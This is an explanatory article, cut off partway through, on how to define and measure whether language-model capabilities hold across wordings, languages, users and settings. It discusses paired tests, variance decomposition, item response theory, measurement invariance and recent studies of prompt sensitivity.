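# Which Capabilities of Language Models Hold Across Languages, Users, Tasks and Settings

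## What does it mean for a capability to be robust?

A language model's capability is robust when the model does a task about as well whatever the circumstances. Robustness matters because researchers can test a model in only a few circumstances, often in English, with tidy wording and a fixed set of tools, while people use it in many more. A model that solves school algebra in English may do worse in Yoruba, when a pupil phrases the question badly, or when it has no access to a calculator.

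A language model is a program that takes in text and scores every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary for how well it would continue that text. Other software uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to work on. The same question, such as the sum of 23 and 34, can be written as many different prompts. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets different laboratories compare models by the same measure. A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop, so that it can, for instance, search the web, read the results and search again.

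### Capability, performance and disposition

A model can respond differently to the same arithmetic problem depending on how it is asked. For example, if a patient weighs 68 kg, the dose is 15 mg per kg, and the solution contains 40 mg per millilitre, the patient needs 25.5 millilitres. A hypothetical model answers correctly when it has room to write out its working, and continues to do so when the weight and dose change. When it is told to reply with only a number, it answers 22.5. When a user writes that the patient is her mother and that she has the syringe in her hand, the model gives no figure and advises her to call a pharmacist.

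Capability is what a model can do when the task and set-up bring out the ability, and the first format shows that this model can do the sum. Performance is how well it did on a given test under given conditions. The model was right in the first format, wrong in the second, and also wrong in the third if the marking scheme treats a missing figure as an error. Disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, and the advice to ring a pharmacist is an example. A benchmark that used only the second and third formats would give the model no marks, and a reader might conclude that it cannot do the sum.

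Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and lists some factors that can make performance fall below competence: the format of the prompt, how the software splits text into tokens, the length of the input, and restrictions on the output. A single failure or success is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a capability.

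Many researchers call dispositions "propensities". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more of a capability never hurts, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak for the task. In their example, a model that prefers red things has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes the model choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose well. Any wrong choice here comes from the preference rather than an inability to compare two numbers. When they tested six families of models, they predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone,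 which is a fair reason to distinguish the two.

### Success if the model tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on the philosophy of human ability to define what it means to say that a model "can" do something. They propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to try.

Harding and Sharadin reach their definition by rejecting simpler ones. One right answer is not enough to show a capability, because a program that picks tokens at random will occasionally answer any question correctly. A better definition, which they think most practitioners use, credits a model with a capability if there are some conditions (a prompt format, a sampling method, a set of tools) under which it succeeds reliably over many questions. But this definition also counts coincidental successes. Suppose a prompt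 tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 plus 34. The output is correct, but the model has not added the numbers. Harding and Sharadin also give real cases. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that much of the high score that BERT, an early language model, got on tests of logical inference came from three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. The model did worse on new items where those rules gave the wrong answer.

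Hence the clause about trying. In its exact form, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it aims at X, then the output succeeds at X. "Trying" means no more than that explanation, and the account does not require that a model have intentions. To find out whether an output counts as an attempt, Harding and Sharadin suggest a test in two parts:

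- the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to X;
- the output stays the same when the input changes in a way that does not matter to X.

In the dosing problem, raising the patient's weight to 72 kg should change the answer, but replacing "how many millilitres" with "what volume" should not. The model instructed to print 57 fails the first part of this test because it also prints 57 for 24 plus 34. In the full procedure, an evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts to answer, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under any single set of conditions.

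This gives a sensible interpretation of refusals. Developers often finish a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities this leaves the ability in place and changes how often the model tries to use it. They reason that the training changes the model's parameters only slightly, that a small amount of extra training undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. On this view, the model that sends the daughter to a pharmacist can still do the arithmetic.

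Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could make a model attempt, say, hate speech. Most people would want to say that the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The conditional account of human ability has faced the same problem for decades. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) retells Keith Lehrer's case of someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. She would take one if she chose to, but she is unable to choose to, so it seems wrong to say that she can take one. A later version of the account requires an action that is "practically available" to the agent and would succeed if she tried it, but the encyclopedia notes that its proposers do not explain what makes an action available to one person and unavailable to another. For a model that produces only text, Harding and Sharadin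 suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to output a string that counts as performing it. Ability then declines gradually as training lowers that likelihood. This is plausible for models, but someone must still decide how low the likelihood can fall before the model no longer counts as having the ability.

Some philosophers doubt that the approach can be saved. In *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* (2024), Wolfgang Schwarz describes two people, each of whom can do something that would amount to saving some miners. The conditional account implies that only one of them can save the miners, and Schwarz sees no useful sense of "can" that fits this verdict. Evaluators can test models without a finished theory of ability, as long as they count attempts and non-attempts separately.

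The second part of the test can hide a lack of robustness. If a harmless rewording changes the model's answer from 25.5 to 22.5, the test classes the output as a non-attempt and the evaluator discards it. Brittleness then reduces the number of attempts, while the success rate on the remaining questions may look excellent. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. In practice, an evaluator would have to report the share of discarded outputs alongside the success rate, since otherwise a robust capability and a fragile one can have the same success rate.

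### Reliably, but over what range?

By this definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions. It can therefore have a capability and still fail in most of the places where people would like to use it. Robustness concerns whether the model also succeeds in those places.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a human parallel, a tennis player who can hit a serve only on a well-kept court with hardly any wind and no distractions. She has the ability, but it is "local", while a player who can serve in a wider range of conditions has a more "global" one. Romy Jaster's theory of ability, described in the same entry, requires a person to succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to succeed. Someone must define "sufficiently high" and "relevant", as well as "reliably" when the term is applied to a model.

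How reliably a model must succeed should depend on the capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the chance of a correct answer reaches a stated minimum, which excludes lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful capability, even one success may be a concern. Which variations are relevant depends on where the model will be used. Someone evaluating a model for use in only one language has no reason to translate the questions. A model that has only memorised answers lacks the general capability, but it may still work well where nobody asks it anything new.

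*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share similar conditions, so the range is part of the definition. A single failed item is only an observation, since the failure may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer. This definition avoids the awkward question of whether a model is trying, but it seems to make a model that consistently refuses look much like one that consistently fails.

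Under any of these definitions, the range has to cover the things that vary in use. Context here means everything that can vary around the same underlying task, and it has five parts. In the dosing problem, the *wording* could be terse or rambling, the *language* could be Swahili, and the *user* could be a ward nurse or a patient's frightened daughter. The *content* could be garden fertiliser instead of medicine, with the same arithmetic. The *setting* covers the tools, the software and the limits on computation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "operational context" for much of the setting: how the model is accessed, its configuration, its tools, its budget and the hardware.

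The boundary between a model and its setting is partly a convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and whatever varies as background. Where the boundary is drawn can affect whether a model counts as having a capability. For example, if a company puts a perfect content filter in front of a model that can produce hate speech, the model and filter together cannot produce it.

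### Three claims about accuracy

Let A(t, c) be a model's accuracy on task t in context c, meaning the share of questions it gets right there. The less A(t, c) changes when c changes and t stays the same, the more robust the model is. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) already scored models over many such combinations. It defined each test scenario by a task, a domain and a language, and included both accuracy and robustness among its measures. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) describes robustness as stable performance under perturbations (deliberate changes to an input), under distribution shifts (differences between the tested cases and those met in use) and under attack.

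Robustness is separate from how well a model performs. A program that prints random tokens is perfectly robust, because it performs equally badly everywhere. Higher accuracy also doesn't by itself make a model more robust. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks for agents (models that act through tools). Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the models' stated confidence improved only a little. The tests used a single scaffold for each benchmark, so the size of the gap may differ with other scaffolds.

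People who call a model robust may mean that it performs well on average across contexts, that it performs acceptably even in its worst context, or that it keeps its rank among other models. The example below gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two invented models on one task in four languages, with equally difficult tests.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Language 4 | Average | Worst |
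|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model Q | 95 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Models P and Q perform equally well on average across the four languages, but P's worst result is twice as good as Q's. Q is ahead in three of the languages and far behind in the fourth.

P and Q tie when each language gets a quarter of the weight, but the weights could instead match the share of users who speak each language. Suppose the first three languages are equally common. If speakers of Language 4 make up 10% of users, Q averages 88%; if they make up 40%, it averages 72%. P averages 80% in both cases. A firm whose customers all speak the first three languages would reasonably buy Q, while a health service that must answer everyone would do better with P. The stakes also matter. Rabanser and colleagues observe that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable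 in an assistant, but not in an agent that works unsupervised.

A stable ranking gives a buyer only limited evidence of robustness. If one model falls from 90% to 60% between two languages and another falls from 80% to 50%, their order stays the same, but neither model is robust. Conversely, two models at 81% and 80% can swap places when each score moves by a single point, which hardly matters.

P might get the same 80% of questions right in every language, or a different 80% in each. Its accuracy is equally robust either way, but its consistency, meaning how often it gives the same result on equivalent versions of one question, is much lower in the second case. A user who asks the same question in two languages would then sometimes get a right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other.

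### When the answer ought to change

A(t, c) measures accuracy, not consistency, so the evaluator has to score each answer against the one that is correct in that context. For example, if users ask which side of the road they must drive on, the correct answer is the left for someone in London and the right for someone in Paris. A model that gave both of them the same answer would be consistent but wrong for one of them.

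This takes care because language and place are easy to confuse. A French speaker who asks which side of the road to drive on in London should be told, in French, to drive on the left. Translating the question should not change the answer, but asking about Paris instead should. If a test translates the question without naming a country, the model has to guess whether the evaluator meant to change only the language or the country as well. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the location matters to the task and the language does not. They admit that this distinction is sometimes hard to draw, and that for some capabilities, such as translation, any change to the input may matter.

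The nurse and the daughter are a harder case. Both need 25.5 millilitres, so giving them different numbers would be an error. Whether the model should give the daughter a number at all is a question about its disposition, and its deployers must decide this before anyone can grade the answer she gets.

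## How can robustness be measured?

To measure robustness, an evaluator gives a model two or more versions of the same task and compares its scores. The versions should differ in only one respect, and the evaluator has to check whether any gap between the scores is larger than chance would produce.

### A controlled test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model solves dosing problems as well when nurses type them in a hurry as when they type carefully. An evaluator collects 200 problems, each with an answer that a pharmacist has checked. She then writes a terse, unpunctuated version of each problem and keeps the numbers, the language and the model's tools the same. If she also took away the model's calculator, she could not tell which change had lowered the score.

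Next she runs each version several times, because the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The software around a model picks tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it and still saw results change between runs, which they attributed to causes such as rounding errors and the load on shared servers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes what the evaluator is measuring. In one of his examples, a model that averages 67% on true-or-false questions at the normal temperature would average 75% at zero.

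Running each question more times makes the overall score more precise, but only up to a limit. Miller works out a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error, or typical chance error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

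Whether that error matters depends on what the score is for. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. The hospital cares about next month's dosing problems, so it needs generalized accuracy, with its wider margin of error.

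### Why paired comparison needs fewer questions

Suppose the model is run once on each version and gets 180 of the 200 problems right in the tidy version and 168 in the terse one. Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. Of the 200 problems, 16 went from right to wrong, 4 went from wrong to right, and the other 180 were right both times or wrong both times.

For each problem, d is the terse score minus the tidy score, so it is −1, 0 or 1. The standard error of the average difference over n problems is √(Var(d)/n), which here is 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average, so the terse wording seems to lower scores, probably by between 1.7 and 10.3 points.

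If the evaluator had used 200 problems for the tidy version and a different 200 for the terse one, the same two scores would have been weaker evidence of a difference, because the second set might have been harder. The standard error would have been 3.3 points, and the interval would have included zero. She would have needed about 465 problems in each set to match the precision of the paired test.

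The saving comes from the last term in the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Problems that are hard in one wording are usually hard in the other, so the covariance is positive and pairing subtracts it from the variance of the difference. If the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

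Evaluators must not count several runs or translations of one problem as independent evidence. MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. When Miller treated each problem and its translations as one cluster, the standard error was 1.88 times as large as when he treated every translation as a new question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases similarly, by resampling whole questions. It also includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where any method that regularly finds a difference is detecting noise.

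### Dividing up the variation

An evaluator who wants to study wording and language together can use a crossed design, in which every question appears in every wording and every language. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, then divides the variation in the scores among its sources. For one model, it writes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + question + wording + language + question×wording + question×language + wording×language + question×wording×language + run

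Each term after the average is a deviation with its own variance. The question term is large if some questions are harder than others everywhere, and the language term is large if the whole test is harder in some languages. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

Interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, are easy to miss in averages. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 90% of runs in English and 70% in Swahili, and another in 60% and 40%. Its accuracy is 20 points lower in Swahili on both questions, so language and question don't interact. Now suppose the figures are 90% and 50% for the first question, and 50% and 90% for the second. The model averages 70% in each language, even though its accuracy on each question differs by 40 points between the two.

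Repeated runs are necessary here too. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, had only one score for each combination of conditions, so it could not separate the largest interaction from error. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It splits the variance in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to changes in the prompt, and defines brittleness as the prompt's share of the total. It ran each version only once, so some of that share may be run-to-run noise, and it treats the share as an upper limit.

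The variances also tell an evaluator where to spend money. With N questions, W wordings and R runs of each, in one language, the variance of the average score is:

V(question)/N + V(wording)/W + V(question×wording)/(N×W) + V(run)/(N×W×R)

If an evaluator uses only one prompt wording, adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from that wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows in simulations that confidence intervals that ignore this kind of error become less trustworthy as a test grows. In the paper's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in the average score, and terms involving the prompt made up 2.7%. The best plan was therefore to add questions first and to add wordings once the questions ran out. A plan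 that used its budget to run each question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

The same method can show whether differences between models would hold under new conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on every combination of four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. It then calculated a generalizability coefficient, which is close to 1 when differences between models persist across conditions and close to 0 when they do not. The coefficient was 0.25, largely because models that did well on one benchmark did not do well on others. With only five models, this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0 to 0.88).

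### Formulas for robustness and consistency

In the table below, A₀ is accuracy on the original version, A₁ to Aₘ are the accuracies on m altered versions, and p is the chance that a model succeeds on a given task in one run. The formulas with k assume that the runs are independent.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | A₀ − (A₁ + … + Aₘ)/m | average loss of accuracy |
| Worst-case accuracy | min(A₀, A₁, …, Aₘ) | accuracy in the least favourable version |
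| Strict agreement | questions with the same answer in every version ÷ all questions | how often the version makes no difference |
| Clamped accuracy ratio | min(perturbed/baseline, 1) | share of the original accuracy that remains |
| pass@k | average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k | chance that at least one of k runs succeeds |
| pass^k | average over tasks of p^k | chance that all k runs succeed |
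| Outcome consistency | average over tasks of (2p − 1)² | 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails, 0 if each is a coin toss |

In the hospital's test, 20 problems changed from right to wrong or back, but the mean drop of 6 points, the worst-case accuracy of 84% and the clamped ratio of 0.93 don't show this. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the share of problems whose result changes in either direction, which is 10% here. It counts improvements as a lack of robustness because a model that succeeds only after a rewording still depends on the wording.

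*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) uses strict agreement as its main measure. Strict agreement compares a model's answers with each other, so a model can get a perfect score by giving the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

Chance lowers worst-case accuracy, the lowest score a model gets across different wordings of the same questions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording. If an evaluator tries ten wordings, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average. To see how much of a drop is due to chance, the evaluator can run the original wording ten times and take the lowest of those scores.

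The clamped ratio, which Rabanser and colleagues use, also tends to make a robust model look less robust than it is. Suppose a model scores 80% on the baseline and, by chance, is equally likely to score 84% or 76% on the altered version. The ratio is capped at 1 for the higher score and is 0.95 for the lower one, so it averages 0.975 even though the model's underlying accuracy is the same. Equal drops in percentage points also give different ratios. A fall from 90% to 80% gives 0.89, while a fall from 20% to 10% gives 0.5.

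### Two agents that score 90%

Two hypothetical agents are tested on 100 tasks. Agent A always solves 90 of them and never solves the other 10. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving each task.

| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Agent B | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

For Agent B, pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. B fails unpredictably, which makes it risky to leave unsupervised. But if someone can easily check the results, they can rerun a failed task, and a second or third attempt will nearly always succeed.

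Real tests show milder versions of this contrast. NIST reports that a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent from run to run on the table problems than on the fallacy problems, but their scores differed more between questions.

When tasks differ in difficulty, a baseline that treats them as equally difficult underestimates how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose each task has a yes-or-no answer. An evaluator who knows only that an agent scores 90% might assume it has a 90% chance of success on every task, and so expect the same answer in all five runs on 59% of tasks. That is the result for Agent B. Agent A gives the same answer in all five runs on every task because some tasks are easy for it and others are impossible, so its higher agreement isn't evidence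 of impressive robustness. The baseline is too low for Agent A because the average of p⁵ across tasks is higher than the fifth power of the average p, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use a baseline of this kind. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that models classify as positive or negative, the models gave the same answer across 24 versions for 81% to 94% of reviews, while the baseline predicted 33% to 54%. Part of that gap probably arises because a few reviews are hard in every version. A fairer baseline would be the agreement among 24 runs of a single version.

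Evaluators have to estimate p from a few runs, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, Agent B's measured outcome consistency would average about 0.71, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. To remove this bias, evaluators can replace C, the value measured from K runs per task, with (K × C − 1)/(K − 1).

### When the versions are not equivalent

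All these formulas assume that the altered version poses the same problem as the original. Changing a single word in a paraphrase can break this assumption. If "40 mg per millilitre" becomes "40 mg per vial", nobody can work out the volume, so a model's failure to give it is not an error.

Romanou and colleagues accept a change only if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark, and three experts also checked a sample of the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. Of the cases judged, 99.8% had kept the crucial information. Otmakhova and colleagues went further with their classification tasks by having four people check each altered text and reject it if it lacked the intended change or no longer read fluently. For most kinds of change, 70% to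 90% of the texts passed. Annotators then chose the correct answer without seeing the original one, so the researchers could also use changes that are meant to alter the answer, such as negation.

Translation can make a question harder even when it introduces no obvious mistake, for example because a common English word has only a rare equivalent in the other language. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder or easier for one group than for another group of equal ability.

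To detect it, researchers can use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When a model's ability θ equals a question's difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models to the answers of about 100 language models on MGSM in eleven languages and on Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven. A language model may be weaker in Swahili overall, so they had to separate the difficulty of a language from the difficulty of individual questions. They took the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages, used them as anchors to put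 each language on the same scale as English, and looked for other questions whose difficulty had changed.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of those from Global MMLU shifted significantly in difficulty. The average shift on MGSM was 1.14 units, enough to reduce a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 24% if the question became harder. Swahili had the highest share of shifted questions on Global MMLU, at 69%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may show a different pattern. If poor translation made every question harder, including the anchors, the method would wrongly count the whole effect as the models' weakness in that language.

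### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same ability at the same difficulty in every group. Without it, a lower average score in one language could mean either that the model is less able in that language or that the test is harder.

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes the usual procedure, which relies on factor analysis. Researchers model the score on each question as:

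score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly the score rises with ability, and the intercept is the expected score of someone with average ability. Researchers then fit a series of stricter models:

- In the configural model, the same questions measure the same abilities in every group.
- In the metric model, each question must also have the same loading in every group.
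- In the scalar model, each question must have the same intercept as well.

If a stricter model fits the data much worse than the one before it, the test fails at that step. Researchers can compare group averages only if the scalar model holds. *Perceived stress during the prenatal period* gives an example from a questionnaire used in several countries. On a measure of fit where 1 is best, the configural model scored 0.963 and the metric model 0.949, but the scalar model scored only 0.774, so the researchers concluded that they could not compare average stress between the sites.

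How large a drop counts as a failure is partly a matter of convention. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* allows a fall of 0.010 on the same measure, and notes that researchers disagree about the cut-offs. Under that limit, the stress questionnaire would have narrowly failed at the metric step too.

Item response theory can play the same role for right-or-wrong answers. A question's difficulty corresponds to the intercept, and its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers) corresponds to the loading. Dhar and colleagues measured how consistently the MGSM questions ranked across languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was about 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. They did not run the full sequence of invariance tests, but these figures suggest that translated benchmarks might fail at the metric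 step as well as the scalar one.

The same concern applies when researchers give language models tests designed for people. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should check invariance before interpreting a model's score on such a test as they would a person's. This check is not always possible. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that no standard model of human personality fitted language models' answers acceptably, so there was no common structure to compare.

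### Contamination and unreliable graders

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can distort a robustness test in either direction. A model that has memorised the original questions but not their paraphrases will lose accuracy when the wording changes, and will look brittle because its original score was too high. A model that recognises a famous puzzle however it is phrased will look more robust than it is. Contamination can also widen the measured gap between languages if the English test has been online for years and the translation is new.

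Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a contaminated model would score well on the original questions but not on their paraphrases, and they saw little sign of this. That is reasonable evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but the comparison would not detect a model that recalls an answer from the gist of the question. New, unpublished questions are a better safeguard.

Finally, the grader can be wrong. Many evaluators use a language model to grade answers, and that model may be stricter with some kinds of text than others. If it understands English better than Swahili, its mistakes in grading Swahili will look like a weakness in the tested model. Messing examined a safety benchmark on which three language models judged the answers. Differences between the judges, including those that depended on the item or the prompt, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Adding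 judges reduces this variance, but judges can agree and still be wrong, so the evaluator also needs people to grade a sample from each version without knowing which version it came from.

Answer keys contain errors too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. Accuracy was considerably higher on the corrected set, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent graded against a wrong key can fail in every run and every version of a task.

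### Natural and synthetic variation

The hospital could skip the rewriting and collect real messages from its nurses. These would contain the abbreviations, omissions and half-finished sentences that the model will have to handle in use. But a hurried nurse may also be dealing with a sicker patient and a more complicated dose, so a lower score on hurried messages would not show that the wording caused the errors. Someone would also have to work out the correct answer to each message. Synthetic perturbations avoid both problems because the evaluator changes one thing and already knows the answer, but she may test changes that real users seldom make.

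Studies of synthetic changes disagree on which kind does the most harm. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found that typos and spacing errors hurt models more than paraphrases did. In FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues found that fluent changes to grammar and style did more damage than scrambled letters. The studies used different tasks and scores, which may explain some of the disagreement. The source of the paraphrases may also matter. GPT-4o wrote the ones in Brittlebench, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make a question easier by tidying it up. GPT-4o also produced the fluent changes in FLUKE, so neither study shows how models handle the way people really write.

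The two approaches work best together. The hospital could read a few hundred real messages to see how, and how often, nurses depart from tidy wording. It could then ask nurses to rewrite the 200 checked problems in those ways, and weight the results for each kind of rewriting by how common it is on the wards.

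## Does rewording a request change what a model can do?

Rewording a request often changes how well a model performs, and in some older models it changed scores enormously. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model still has a capability if it succeeds reliably with at least one wording, but a user who chooses a bad wording still gets a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity to wording disappears once a model is good enough at a task.

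### Sensitivity to formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied how much accuracy depends on the format of a prompt. They made small formatting changes that kept the meaning the same, such as changing "Question:" to "QUESTION -". The prompts were few-shot, meaning they contained some solved examples before the real question. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Sensitivity to format remained in larger models, with more solved examples, and after extra training in following instructions.

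Sclar and colleagues also found that a format's success with one model only weakly predicted its success with another. An evaluator who compares two models in a single format may therefore favour one of them by accident.

Two years after the formatting results, *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raised the question of whether prompt sensitivity is a defect in the models or a product of how researchers evaluate them. Rigid scoring is one way an evaluation could create the effect. If a grading program accepts only the letter B, and a new format leads the model to write "The answer is B", the program marks the answer wrong. Accuracy could then drop sharply even though the model picks the same option every time. A person reading the answers would notice no loss, but a company whose software expects a single letter would have a problem.

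Newer models seem less sensitive to formatting, although the studies used different tasks and prompts. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested models such as Llama 4 on prompts with tabs in place of spaces or with strings of random characters around the text. This noise explained at most about 0.5% of the variance in scores on any dataset. Even a share that small can reflect a meaningful effect, because most of the variance in right-or-wrong scores comes from differences between questions. On MMLU, the reported effect works out to a gap of 3 to 4 points in accuracy between the best and worst noise settings. The analysis also pooled nine models, so opposite effects on different models would have cancelled out.

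Otmakhova and colleagues found that changes to spelling, capital letters or punctuation affected whether GPT-5 answered correctly on only 1% of school mathematics problems. A 76-point swing from formatting would be surprising in such a model, at least on a task that is easy for it.

### The argument that robustness comes with mastery

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a model becomes robust on a task by becoming good at it, so a question that is easy for the model should be easy in any wording. They think earlier researchers missed this by testing robustness mainly on difficult tasks, where models are unsure of the answer however the question is phrased.

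They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 100 examples from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, the set of film reviews. The others were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, RewardBench (judging which answer is better) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Every example appeared in 24 configurations, which combined:

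- two paraphrases of the prompt;
- two or four solved examples;
- no noise, altered spaces, or random characters at both ends;
- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6.

They measured robustness as strict agreement across all 24. Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. On IMDB, agreement was high, at 81% to 94%, and accuracy was 95% to 97%. Robustness was lowest on GPQA, where average accuracy was 45%.

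Results from ToRR, an existing benchmark of ten datasets about tables, were similar. Models tended to be more robust on the datasets where they were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two measures across datasets. On questions about Wikipedia tables, most models scored between 80% and 90%, and robustness was roughly 75%. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, accuracy was typically around 40% and robustness around 50%.

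FinQA also shows a weakness in ToRR's robustness measure. The measure depends on how much a model's score on each example varies, so a model that consistently fails can rate as robust. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4% on FinQA but had the highest robustness of the 14 models listed, at 63%.

The clearest evidence that robustness depends on more than mastery of the task comes from two of OpenAI's open-weight models. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by only one point in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, they differed by 6 points in accuracy and 40 points in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept that models can differ in this way but consider such differences modest compared with the overall trend.

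They conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, and that high accuracy on a task is a good sign that a model is ready for use on it. They tested no closed models because of the cost, and they warn against applying the results to tasks that involve tools. The recommendation also depends on how much inconsistency a user can accept. Even on IMDB, between 6% and 19% of reviews got a different answer in at least one configuration, which would hardly matter to someone counting favourable reviews but would be a serious problem in a system that approved medicines.

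### The argument that accuracy runs ahead of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues reached a less comforting conclusion from tests of agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that may require them to search the web, read files and run code to find a short answer. They also attempted the 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service simulation.

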